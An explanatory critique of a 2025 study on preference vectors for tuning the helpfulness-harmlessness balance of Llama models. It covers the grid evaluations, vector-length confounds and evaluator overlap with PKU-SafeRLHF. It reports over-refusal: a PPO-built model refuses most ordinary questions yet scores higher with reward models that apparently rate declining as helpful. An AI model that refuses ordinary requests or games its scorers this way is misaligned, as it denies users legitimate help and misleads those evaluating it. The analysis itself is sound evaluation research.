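Retraining a model for every point on a curve is expensive. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, found a cheaper way. For each goal, they trained one copy of a model with DPO on the usual pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives a preference vector for that goal. Any balance then takes only an addition:

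new weights = starting weights + a × helpfulness vector + b × harmlessness vector.

Changing a and b takes seconds and needs no further training. Liang and colleagues tested 25 combinations of values between −1 and 1 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then 25 between 0.5 and 1.5. The scores changed smoothly, and the finer grid showed only mild tradeoffs. This may be because the two vectors pointed in partly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.4.

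The method meets several of the conditions for a fair comparison. Both vectors come from the same SFT model and the same dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The grids give many points, and the scores are graded rather than simple counts of refusals. But equal values of a and b don't guarantee equal KL divergence.

Unequal distances also make one of their experiments harder to interpret. Using only the copies trained on the usual pairs gave the 8-billion-parameter model 1.5 for helpfulness and 1.3 for harmlessness, compared with 2.0 and 3.3 for the full vectors. But if the two copies moved equally far from the starting model, the full vectors are about 1.8 times as long, so some of the gain may come from moving further. Liang and colleagues could have checked this by increasing a and b for the shorter vectors.

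The evaluators are a bigger weakness. The scoring models for both grids were also trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, so they probably reflected the same preferences as the models they scored. Liang and colleagues also used GPT-4o and human reviewers, but only to compare finished models at the default setting, a = b = 1. In the human comparison, preference vectors won 77.5% of the time on helpfulness and 52.2% on harmlessness. A rewritten version of BFPO won less often on both (52.3% and 34.1%). Safe RLHF won less often than preference vectors on helpfulness (31.8%) but slightly more often on harmlessness (55.0%).

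The over-refusal test comparing preference vectors with Safe RLHF used 817 ordinary factual questions from TruthfulQA. GPT-4o rated each response from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (full refusal), and the average was 0.10 for preference vectors and 0.21 for Safe RLHF. Because the test didn't target harmless questions that sound dangerous, a model could do well on it and still refuse to explain how to kill a Linux process.

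Even this easy test exposed a serious problem when Liang and colleagues built the vectors with PPO instead of DPO.

| Llama 8B, vectors built with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| PPO | 2.5 | 5.9 | 0.70 |

The PPO version scored better on both goals under the scoring models, yet it refused most ordinary questions. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. A likely explanation, based on Kim and colleagues' observation about PKU-SafeRLHF, is that a scoring model trained on this dataset may rate declining and redirecting the user as helpful.

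The grids used these same scoring models, so over-refusal could be rising even where the scores are smooth and the tradeoffs look mild. To check, an evaluator trained on other data could measure how often the model at each point refuses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The models for this test already exist, and each new balance takes one addition.
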